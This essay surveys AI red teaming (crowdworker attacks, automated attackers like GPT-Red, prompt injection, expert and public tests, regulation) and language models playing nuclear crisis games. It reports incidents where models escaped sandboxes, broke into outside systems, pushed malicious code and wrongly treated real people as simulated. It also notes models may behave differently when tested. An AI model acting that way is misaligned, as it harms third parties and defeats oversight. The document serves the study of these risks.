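Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic used paid workers on a much larger scale in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). They recruited 324 people, who made 38,961 attacks. Each worker chose a subject and tried to get a model to say something harmful. The model gave two replies at every turn, the worker picked the more harmful one, and the conversation continued from that reply. At the end, the worker rated how well the attack had worked. The choices between replies could also serve as training data, because they showed which answers a model should avoid.

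The workers tested models of three sizes and four kinds. The first kind was a plain language model. The second had written instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless. The third drafted 16 replies and showed only the two that a separate program scored as least harmful. Anthropic trained the fourth with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce the kind they prefer. Only the fourth kind was harder to provoke at larger sizes. The third was difficult to provoke at every size, but often because it gave evasive answers.

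The study let Anthropic compare models, but its numbers are less reliable than they look. About 50 of the workers made roughly 80 per cent of the attacks, so the results depended heavily on a few people's habits and imagination. Reviewers who looked at a sample of the conversations also often disagreed about whether an attack had worked.

Developers still pay people for this work in 2026. They describe it in system cards, the reports on testing and risks that they publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, says the company hires workers through outside platforms for "adversarial testing", among other tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra handled difficult requests, some of them from human red teamers, more safely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.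 People can find a new kind of failure, but they work too slowly to write enough examples to train a large model.

### A model that writes the questions

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues at DeepMind and New York University used a language model to write test questions. It produced 500,000 questions, and a chatbot based on DeepMind's largest model answered them. A third program flagged 18,444 of the answers, or 3.7 per cent, as offensive. The chatbot also sometimes repeated passages from its training data.

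The researchers then trained the questioner by rewarding it whenever the chatbot gave an offensive answer. In one version, more than 40 per cent of the questions succeeded, but nearly four in five of them contained the same word, because the questioner repeatedly exploited one weakness. A red team can therefore have a high success rate while exploring very little, and a developer who fixes that one weakness may think the model is much safer than it is. The success rate also depended on the third program, which could miss an offensive answer or flag a harmless one.

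OpenAI has taken this approach furthest in public. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes an attacking model that looked for weaknesses in the AI agent in OpenAI's web browser. A prompt injection is an instruction that someone plants where an AI system will read it, such as in an email or a web page, to make the system act against its user. OpenAI also uses the term for a user's direct attempts to override the system's rules.

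OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a more powerful successor. OpenAI trained the attacker alongside a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward for each valid failure it caused, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, attacks that had worked before stopped working, so GPT-Red had to find new ones to keep earning rewards. Perez's questioner had lacked this incentive to vary its attacks.

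OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red teamers on scenarios that were not part of its training. GPT-Red succeeded against the older GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of the scenarios, while the humans succeeded in 13 per cent. These figures do not show how many tries or how much money each side needed. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to sell an expensive item for 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order.

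OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed against only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. A model ought to do well against an attacker it has practised against, so a test by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, is a better check. It used 1,810 attacks collected from contests in 2026, all of which hid instructions in material that an AI agent would read. OpenAI reports that, with 15 tries per scenario, the attacks had an estimated success rate of 27 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5 per cent against GPT-6 Astra. These figures are not directly comparable with the 0.05 per cent, because the attacks were of a different type and allowed repeated tries. They show that the newer model was better at resisting attacks from outside the company, but that an attacker who kept trying still had a fair chance of success.

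Repeated attempts greatly increase an attacker's chance of success. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 15 attempts has about a 14 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also ran automated searches for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse. It was most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. One part of this testing took the equivalent of about 200,000 hours, or nearly 23 years, on a single A100, a common AI chip, counting only the computing used by the model under attack. The searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write attack software, and OpenAI added protections against them. OpenAI also tested the model on prompts from an attacker it had kept out of the training,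 which guards against the problem with GPT-Red's own figures.

### Outside experts before a release

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Between those dates, it gave access to more than 50 outside experts in fields such as chemistry, nuclear risk, computer security, law and education. They tested early versions of the model as well as later ones with more safeguards. Experts can recognise dangers that paid workers without their training would miss. Someone who is not a chemist, for example, would struggle to tell a wrong or dangerous chemistry answer from a good one.

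One expert connected GPT-4 to tools for searching chemistry papers and suppliers' catalogues, then had it find purchasable compounds similar to a known leukaemia drug. He chose a harmless example, but the test showed that tools made the model more capable and possibly more dangerous. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, tested whether early versions of GPT-4 could acquire money and copy themselves without human help, and found them ineffective at it.

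OpenAI used the experts' findings to train the model and improve its filters. By its own measure, the released GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than its predecessor to answer forbidden requests. The company made many changes at once, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the experts. OpenAI also acknowledged that its choice of experts favoured people from English-speaking, Western countries and people with ties to the AI research community, who would probably notice some harms more readily than others.

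Outside testers now have more specialised jobs. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used four private red-teaming organisations that had tested its earlier models. Unlike ordinary users, they could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which covered how much forbidden help it unlocked and how much of the model's ability survived. OpenAI's own searches had found new jailbreaks, but its testers could also read the model's reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules. The four organisations might have reported some too if they had had the same access or looser criteria.

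SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested whether Astra's safeguards allowed requests they should refuse and whether they blocked harmless ones. Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it allowed only 95.3 per cent of harmless requests, down from 99 per cent. A red team that counted only successful attacks would have missed these extra refusals, which affect biologists with ordinary questions.

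Anthropic ran most of its tests of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself. It also gave outside evaluators versions of the model with and without training to be harmless, and used their findings in deciding whether to release it. During one outside test, Mythos 5.1 used a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, to read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

In that incident, the model did something wrong that nobody had asked it to do, a kind of failure that the 2022 studies hardly looked for. OpenAI had a more serious case in 2026, known as the Hugging Face incident, when AI agents working on a test of hacking skills broke into another organisation's systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company then paused some of its training for two weeks to make the company's systems more secure.

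OpenAI then built a test based on the incident. It gave models extremely hard hacking problems and placed a tempting shortcut in surrounding infrastructure outside the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, made a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4 per cent of runs at its highest effort, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI warns that this result does not show GPT-6 Astra would respect every limit in real use, since the test covered two planted services in one unusual setting.

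OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested the safeguards. The delay is better evidence that testing can affect a decision than most war games in this history provide. But red teaming was only one of the reasons for it. The company had already concluded that the model might be dangerously good at hacking, and it had the incident to learn from.

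### Opening the test to the public

In August 2023 the organisers of the AI Village at DEF CON, a hackers' conference in Las Vegas, invited anyone attending to attack eight language models. The companies that supplied them included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the White House supported the event. Participants sat at laptops for 50 minutes and chose from a list of challenges, such as getting a model to state a false fact or reveal a hidden number. They did not know whose model they were attacking. Judges then decided which attempts had succeeded.

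According to the organisers' report, 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations, and the judges accepted roughly 15 per cent of these as successes. Participants were especially good at getting models to give wrong answers in arithmetic and geography. A public contest brings in people whom no company would think of hiring, and who have their own languages and ways of asking questions. But the success rate does not measure how often the models failed in ordinary use, because the participants were trying to make them fail, and many were doing it for the first time. The organisers published their report only the following year, by which time the companies had newer models.

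By 2026 contests and rewards had become a regular part of testing. Gray Swan took the attacks it used on GPT-6 Astra from its own contests, so a method that a contestant discovers can become a standard test for later models. Before releasing Claude Fable 5 in June, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for weaknesses they report. ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model* quotes the company as saying that more than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak, and that outside red-teaming organisations then failed to find one.

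A thousand hours of testing is not very long for a model that the public will use. If each participant at DEF CON took only one session, they spent nearly 1,900 hours in total, though the bounty hunters were probably more skilled and had a harder target.

### From a definition to a legal duty

In July 2023, a few weeks before DEF CON, seven AI companies voluntarily promised the White House that insiders and outsiders would red team their models. President Biden's executive order on AI followed in October and gave red teaming an official American definition, "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Apart from the word "testing" and the mention of AI, this is almost exactly the wording of the 2020 report that Brundage and Avin helped to lead. Both texts also say that dedicated "red teams" often do the work, and so much shared wording is unlikely to be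 a coincidence.

The order's definition also included discriminatory answers and unexpected behaviour. A red team could therefore meet it by finding a fault that no attacker had any interest in, so the term no longer meant only imitating an enemy.

The order required companies to report to the government on their most powerful models, including the results of red-team tests. At first the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, more than any known model had used at the time. The order also directed NIST to write guidelines for the tests. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the reporting requirement.

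The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models that could cause harm on a large scale to carry out and document "adversarial testing". The law presumes that a model falls into this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American figure. The main text does not use the term "red teaming", but an annex on technical documents mentions it as an example of adversarial testing. The requirement took effect in August 2025, and the Act gave the European Commission the power to enforce it with fines from August 2026.

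A voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. It lists red teaming as one of several acceptable ways to evaluate a model, along with question sets and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a harmful task. Under the code, developers should also bring in qualified, independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the developer has searched properly and found nobody suitable. Anthropic says it hires its outside evaluators under a framework it wrote to meet the code and a California law on AI transparency.

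European law requires attacks on the most powerful models but gives developers a good deal of choice about who carries them out. A company could probably meet much of this requirement with automated attacks like GPT-Red's. The rule is looser than the one for Europe's largest banks, which must hire outside testers.

### The auditors of December 2026

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House as saying that each would "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". By the end of the month, the companies are also to announce how they will introduce controls to stop their models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls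 are due by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, also reports January dates for reviews by the companies' boards.

The announced commitments do not require auditors or companies to do red teaming. "Monitor model safety" could mean attacking a model, reading reports from people who have attacked it, or checking that the company follows its own procedures. An auditor who checked only the procedures might approve a company whose models had serious weaknesses that nobody had looked for. The controls on access to computer systems would be well suited to red teaming, since OpenAI's test with the tempting shortcut examined much the same behaviour, but the companies have not promised such a test.

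They could also miss the deadline without breaking any law, because the agreement behind these dates is "nonbinding", according to Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Any of the six that offers one of the most powerful general-purpose models in the European Union must still carry out adversarial testing under the AI Act, whatever its auditor decides to examine.

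## How closely AI red teaming follows military and security practice

Red-team tests of AI models and of banks have less in common than their shared legal requirement suggests. European law requires simulated attacks on both the most powerful AI models and the largest banks. As an example of an ordinary model test, suppose a pharmacy chain plans to launch a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. Two weeks before the launch, the developer hires 40 people through an outside platform and gives each 45 minutes to get dangerous advice out of the chatbot. The table compares this invented test with two older exercises.

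| | Naval War College game against Japan | Red-team test of an EU bank | Pharmacy chatbot test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Students play the Japanese fleet | Hired attackers imitate a group likely to attack the bank | Workers try whatever gets a bad answer |
| Defender | Students play the American fleet | The bank's security staff, who get no warning | Only the chatbot's own safeguards |
| Umpire | College staff, using tables | A control group can stop the attack, and the authority confirms that the bank ran the test properly | The workers, the developer's staff or a program |
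| Rules of engagement | The rules of the game | Written limits that protect live systems | A subject and a time limit |
| Who must act | Nobody, though the head of the navy did in 1933 | The bank, which must draw up a repair plan | Nobody, so the developer decides |

### Forty people and a chatbot

The workers don't imitate anyone in particular. One might pose as a doctor, then as a novelist, and stick with whatever works. In their 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues found that companies more often asked testers to look for harmful behaviour in general than for a specific threat, hoping they would try many different things. But testers short of time sometimes kept attacking the same subject because it gave quick results. In the pharmacy test, 30 of the 40 workers might find the same trick for getting advice about sleeping pills, while nobody checks which medicines are dangerous together.

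Imitating an enemy would reveal only some of a chatbot's dangerous failures. A chatbot could recommend a fatal dose of medicine to a parent who mistypes a child's weight, and a tester playing a poisoner would probably never make that mistake.

The chatbot refuses some requests, but it is more like a bank's vault than its guards. In public use, the company might notice that somebody had asked about overdoses fifty times in an hour and block the account. Nobody monitors for this in the test, so the test cannot show whether anyone would notice. OpenAI's attacking model, GPT-Red, faces defenders that adapt, but they are models in training, not the people who would watch for an attack.

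Testing a model, unlike staging a break-in, requires an umpire, because people can disagree about whether an answer is harmful. A worker might accept advice about a double dose that would alarm a pharmacist. Feffer and colleagues sorted 104 research papers by whether people agree about the harm studied. Of these, 69 dealt with disputed harms, such as hate speech, and only 19 with harms that people agree about, such as leaking private information. The other 16 covered both kinds or neither. The need for an umpire makes a model test closer to the Prussian war game than to a break-in. The developer chooses the umpire, who may be the same worker who wrote the attack.

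The workers' instructions can be short because a chatbot that only talks cannot break into anything. Rules of engagement for a bank test also protect the attackers, who would otherwise be committing a crime. According to *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, the usage policies of leading AI companies often do not similarly protect researchers who act in good faith. A pharmacist who tried the same questions on her own after the launch might lose her account.

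When the test ends, the developer has a list of bad answers and must decide whether to release the model on schedule. Feffer and colleagues note that a company's own red team may never recommend stopping a release, because its members have conflicts of interest. Outsiders might recommend it, but they usually have no power to enforce it.

### Whether the tests are theatre

Feffer and colleagues asked whether AI red teaming was "security theater", a measure that reassures people without protecting them. They examined six exercises: the DEF CON contest, two by Anthropic, and one each by Microsoft, OpenAI and DeepMind. All six found harmful or risky behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold a model, and only three produced published examples of the behaviour. The researchers objected that people offered red teaming as an answer to every worry about AI without agreeing on what it was,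 though they did not conclude that the tests were worthless.

Their own evidence offers the best reply, because in every case red teaming found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. The fact that all the models were released also means little, since a bank stays open when hired attackers break in, and repairs the fault. A more serious problem is that companies often said too little about their repairs for outsiders to judge them. The cases also date from 2023 or earlier, and in 2026 testing was one of OpenAI's reasons for delaying parts of GPT-6 Astra's release.

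The survey ends with a list of questions for future tests, including how much risk the company will accept and who is in charge of repairs. If the pharmacy's developer wrote down beforehand that five dangerous answers would postpone the launch, the test could force an unwelcome decision, but without a written limit the developer can call any result acceptable.

Public reports seldom show how companies make such decisions. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did this testing or worked closely with it. One had attacked weather forecasting software and made it produce false disaster warnings. His managers first thought these might make good publicity on social media. Then the team got in through a back door and paused the weather sensors, and the defenders had no way to fix the flaw. The managers, who he said "want the blue team to win," ordered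 the attacks to stop.

An engineer at an online shopping company said it did not want to be the worst in the industry at AI safety, because regulators might notice, but was content to be second worst. More than half of the people interviewed had less than a year's experience, and the researchers found some of them through other interviewees. The interviews therefore show that this kind of pressure exists, but not how common it is.

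### Questions before the product exists

Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming used to be a wider exercise in critical thinking, and that AI developers have kept only the attacks. They want red teams at seven stages of a system's life, from the first idea to retirement. At the first stage, a red team would ask whether the problem needs AI. For the pharmacy, it might ask whether a chatbot should answer questions about doses. The 40 workers would not raise this question, because the developer hired them to attack a product that already existed.

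The historical part of the argument is weak. It relies on the usual account in which red teaming descends from Prussian war games, and it treats arguing against one's own side as the original form. But AI developers took up red teaming mainly from computer security, where specialists were attacking finished systems by the early 1970s. Computer security had never emphasised arguing against one's own side, so AI developers could hardly have lost that practice.

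The proposal does not depend on the history, though, and the Chinese interviews support it. Eleven participants described testing that began only after the software was built, when a serious finding could mean expensive changes. The best objection is that a planner can ignore an argument more easily than a successful attack, as US Central Command's red team found in 2013. A developer would need one red team that attacks and another that only argues, and a rule that somebody must reply to the second team's arguments.

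### One security team or two

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* proposes merging AI red teams with those in computer security, mainly because attackers don't care which part of a system is AI. If the pharmacy's chatbot can look up customers' prescriptions, a prompt injection in one customer's message might make it fetch another customer's records. An AI team that tested only the chatbot's answers could miss this, and so could a security team that tested only the database.

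The paper's evidence is a review of 99 publications on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported the stage where a security team agrees the terms of the test with its host. This is good evidence of a division in the published research, but companies publish little about their own teams, so the division may be smaller in practice.

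The paper also describes a case in which researchers found a way to extract training data from a model and told OpenAI, which fixed the problem. Google later released models with the same weakness. Computer security has established procedures for telling everyone affected by a flaw, and the paper suggests that better coordination might have prevented the weakness from recurring.

Opponents of a merger reply that AI is fundamentally different and that old rules could hold back a fast-changing field. Programmers can often repair ordinary software with a small code change, whereas many weaknesses in AI models have no known fix. The paper answers that security teams already live with such flaws, including Spectre, a family of weaknesses in computer processors. That answer works well when there is an attacker, but it is less useful for a parent who mistypes a child's weight and needs a pharmacist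 to spot the danger. The paper partly accepts this, since it advises security teams to consult psychologists, chemists and other specialists about harms outside their field.

### What the work does to people

Gillespie and colleagues think the closest relative of AI red teaming is content moderation, the work of removing harmful posts from social media. Both jobs deal with hate speech, terrorism, self-harm and child abuse. Social media companies first relied on their own employees' judgement, which often underestimated the harm to women and minorities. Later they moved much of the work to contractors, who had less protection. Gillespie and colleagues fear that AI companies will do the same.

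Their essay draws on earlier research rather than a new study. They work for Microsoft, which has an AI red team, but say they used no inside information. The one documented link they mention between the two kinds of work is that Anthropic consulted moderation specialists when it designed protections for its early crowdworkers. The comparison fits the pharmacy's 40 workers much better than it fits experts testing whether a model can break into a network.

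The jobs also differ, as Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge. A moderator judges what somebody else has made, whereas a red teamer has to help make it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* calls this "interactional labor". For example, a tester might have to write as a white supremacist to see whether the model will produce racist material.

Much of the paper's evidence that this is harmful comes from other activities. In one experiment, people gave electric shocks to a virtual learner and showed signs of stress, although they knew she was not real. The effect was weaker but still present when she communicated only by text. The experiment is a fairly close comparison, but it measured stress at the time, not lasting harm. The paper also cites research finding that American veterans who had killed had more symptoms of trauma, but killing a person is too different from typing to a chatbot for this to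 be much evidence.

The paper's most direct evidence is an earlier study in which red teamers described guilt, poor sleep and intrusive thoughts. Anthropic's crowdworkers, however, felt positively about their tasks. The work troubles some people, but nobody knows how many, or which tasks harm them most.

The interviews by Ren and colleagues suggest that how the work is organised can make the psychological strain worse. Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support. One woman said that her managers had gradually given women the job of checking AI-generated pornography, because men complained or left and the managers thought women were less likely to quit. She was one of only two women in the study, and her account covers only one workplace.

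Red teamers also tended to be junior. In one project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers on the blue team, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Senior engineers can easily ignore an intern who finds a flaw in their design. Israel's devil's advocate department avoids this problem by using experienced officers.

Automation could spare people some of this work, but one tester pointed out that somebody must first label harmful material to train the tools. Gillespie and colleagues add that companies might spend less on protecting the people who still do it.

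### When a test reaches people outside it

The pharmacy's workers needed few rules because their target could only talk. An AI agent with internet access can affect people who never agreed to take part, as UK AISI found in July 2026. In its test, the models were the attackers, and AISI was both host and umpire. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions outside the exercise's limits, in 10 of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17, including an attempt to get malicious code into a real software project, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

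AISI had left internet access on so that the agents could download tools. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone or to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed such instructions. Rules of engagement for human attackers can leave some things unwritten, because a person would already know that breaking into a stranger's project could lead to prosecution.

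The task was also badly set up in some runs, which made it look impossible to complete within the limits when it was not. This explains only part of the behaviour, since agents also exceeded them in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the test in simulation. Mythos 5's reasoning often treated the people it was attacking as simulated, for invalid reasons. In a war game, the umpire decides what is part of the game, but here the attacking model made that judgment itself, incorrectly.

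Clearer instructions might not have been enough. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

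The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, but nobody was watching the agents closely enough to stop them. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network, and staff ended all the runs within an hour. Until then, the defence had depended partly on outsiders, such as the project maintainer who refused the malicious code. AISI is now adding live monitoring and tighter network controls. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI no longer gives models open internet access as standard in its cyber tests.

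Anthropic had trouble with boundaries in its own tests too. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems. The test instructions stated explicitly that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but this was false because a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Claude therefore had a better reason to think its targets were simulated than Mythos 5 had in AISI's test.

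Anthropic found three of these cases by searching about 141,000 records of test runs. It found the fourth while collecting records for METR, an outside evaluator, because the first search had missed some runs with internet access. This is a good argument for an outside umpire, since just preparing for one exposed a gap in the company's own search. AISI also planned to have METR review its July test.

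AISI could change its own procedures after the incident, but whether it tests a new model still depends on the developer. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI, the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Other outside evaluators did test the model, but Anthropic had hired them. A large EU bank may also hire its own attackers, but it cannot decline a test once the authority has selected it.

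## Crisis games with and about AI

AI developers took red teaming mainly from computer security, but researchers have also reused the crisis game. In some of the new games, AI models play the governments, and in others, people play governments and companies while an imaginary AI grows more powerful.

Armed forces have a practical interest in how language models play crisis games. In 2023 the Pentagon was already testing five language models on planning for a simulated conflict. An officer who asks a model how to respond to an enemy's troop movements needs to know whether it tends to recommend force.

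### Eight nations and one model

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) set eight imaginary nations against one another for 14 days, with the same language model playing all eight. They named the nations after colours, as American war planners had done before 1941. Red refuses to recognise Pink's independence, much as China refuses to recognise Taiwan's, and Orange wants its historic borders back.

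Each day, the model playing a nation writes its private reasoning and chooses up to three actions from a list of 27, which runs from peace talks to nuclear attack. It can also send messages. Fixed numbers determine how an action changes a nation's military strength and other resources. A separate model, GPT-3.5, does part of an umpire's job by summarizing the consequences for the next day. Nobody tells the players that they are in a simulation.

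The researchers scored a peaceful action at −2, a violent one at 28 and a nuclear attack at 60, so 30 peaceful actions offset one nuclear attack. They ran each of five models ten times from each of three starting situations, for a total of 150 games.

All five models escalated at the start, even when no nation had attacked another beforehand, and none clearly de-escalated later. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. In the peaceful starting situation, 0.21 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions were nuclear attacks. Because a game contained hundreds of actions, this averages about 1.2 nuclear attacks per game, although a few very violent games could account for most of them. GPT-4-Base, which OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm, once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." About 7 per cent of its actions were nuclear attacks.

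All of these models are now obsolete. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, but most of those are out of date too.

### Models and experts in the same crisis

Rivera's game had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have been more careful. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, gave the same crisis to 214 national security experts in 48 teams and to three OpenAI models. (The conference version by Lamparth and colleagues covers only 107 experts in 21 teams, so both figures are in circulation.)

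In the game, Chinese militia boats crowd an American aircraft carrier and its escorts near Taiwan. The players advise the president on when to open fire and whether to use a new AI-controlled weapon. The president then uses the weapon regardless of their advice. It misfires and kills Chinese crew members, and the players have to recommend what to do next. A single model wrote the discussion for a team of six.

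GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. For GPT-4 the number was ten, and for GPT-4o it was nine. The comparison included only 48 human teams, so it would miss small differences, and the real agreement may be lower. When the researchers added the president's priorities to the instructions, including avoiding a wider crisis, GPT-3.5 fired on the Chinese boats more often.

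The simulated advisers hardly ever disagreed, even when the researchers told them to. The paper calls this a "farcical harmony". Their discussions had almost none of the argument that Herbert Goldhamer had wanted from RAND's players.

The researchers also described every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or every member as an aggressive sociopath, but this made no significant difference to any model's behavior. For red teaming, this is the study's most damaging result, because a player who behaves the same way in every role cannot imitate a particular enemy. Newer models may be better at playing assigned roles. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) uses a similar design, giving several models the briefings and choices that people had received in training exercises.

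### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, a model assesses the crisis, predicts its opponent's next move, announces what it intends to do, and then chooses what it will really do. It has 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and neither side sees the other's choice until both have chosen. Occasionally an accident makes a nuclear move more violent than the player intended, and the opponent does not know it was an accident.

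In one game against Gemini, GPT-5.2 mostly held back for 18 turns. On the nineteenth, facing defeat at the deadline, it ordered a series of tactical nuclear strikes "strictly limited to military targets", but an accident turned them into all-out war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. Opponents reduced their level of force after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks.

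| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |

The win counts exclude games that a model played against itself. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline but in only 17 per cent of its other games. Payne admits that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain all of the difference.

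No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available, which Payne calls "puzzling". The rules partly explain this. The side that takes the more violent action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead wins the game. Nuclear combat also destroys forces, but a player who makes a concession while the other side attacks falls further behind.

The instructions pushed in the same direction. Payne counts Claude's reasoning about a fleeting opportunity as support for a theory of how rising powers behave, but Claude was quoting the scenario, which had told the player that "this opportunity may not come again".

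Payne's 20 games out of 21 are hard to compare fairly with Reid Pauly's finding that human players used nuclear weapons in only two of 26 Cold War games. The Cold War games generally had umpires, whereas Payne's used a formula that rewarded the more violent move. Having people play Payne's game would allow a fairer comparison.

### The model or the game

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected results like Payne's but did not get them at first. Their AI players, Red and Blue, had nuclear weapons and an old border dispute. The players set their own aims and could make any move, and they found ways to avoid war. They did so again after the designers gave Red extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the designers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the tone changed and the players used nuclear weapons.

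League and Dawson suspect that a game's objectives cause escalation more than any tendency in the models does. Rivera and colleagues had suggested that the models learned to escalate from scholars, who write more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down. League and Dawson ran each version of the game only a few times, and they accept that so few runs cannot settle the question.

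Payne's results suggest that the model matters as well. In the same scenario about a threatened alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon, while a game between Claude and Gemini reached threats of all-out nuclear attack within 16. Running Payne's models in League and Dawson's game, with and without the order to Red, would help separate the effect of the model from the effect of the order.

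Small changes in wording can also have large effects. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Elbaum and Panter reran part of Rivera's game with one small model. They added fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800 words, asking the model to think privately about de-escalation before it acted. The average escalation score fell by 57 per cent, and the nuclear attacks stopped. Reducing the randomness of the model's output lowered the score by up to 48 per cent.

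Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature. But their score does not measure whether a nation protected its interests, so a nation that gave away everything could score very well. And if 50 words can make a model so much milder, a different 50 might make it more aggressive.

In an informal test of current models, an even smaller change, swapping only the countries' names, affected one model's decisions. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) described an enemy missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 civilians. Destroying it would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 destroyed the Chinese battery in 10 of 12 runs when playing the United States, but never destroyed the American battery in 12 runs when playing China. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this bias.

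An American officer using Sonnet 5.5 to play China might therefore face an opponent reluctant to attack Americans. Japanese officers had a similar problem when they gamed Midway in May 1942, because the player commanding the American carriers kept them at home.

### What repetition adds

The Pentagon played Proud Prophet only once, but Lamparth and colleagues could run 80 simulated games for each version of their game. If a model started no nuclear war in 80 games, a researcher could be 95 per cent confident that it would start one in fewer than about 4 per cent of such games.

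A model can replay a game with one fact changed and no memory of the previous round. Human players remember their last game, so experts asked to play both sides of Fitoussi's test would soon have noticed what he was doing.

The models also leave a written record of their reasoning. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne says he wanted to know why the models made their choices as well as what they chose, and they produced more than 700,000 words of explanation. These explanations may be incomplete or wrong, since the reasons a model gives can differ from what led to its choice.

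However, running one model 80 times is different from having 80 people play. If the model is wrong about how Chinese leaders think, it will probably repeat the error in every run, which would make the error look like a reliable result. The Sigma games had a milder form of this problem.

The results also apply only to that model in that game. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) does not claim that models behave like states or their leaders. A real president would have to consider allies, voters and the possible death of family members.

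A model may also behave differently in use than in a game. It might act more carefully when it detects that it is being tested. It might also mistake a real situation for a simulated one. During the UK AI Security Institute's test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 often treated real people as simulated. A model that made that mistake while advising a government could treat a real crisis as a game.

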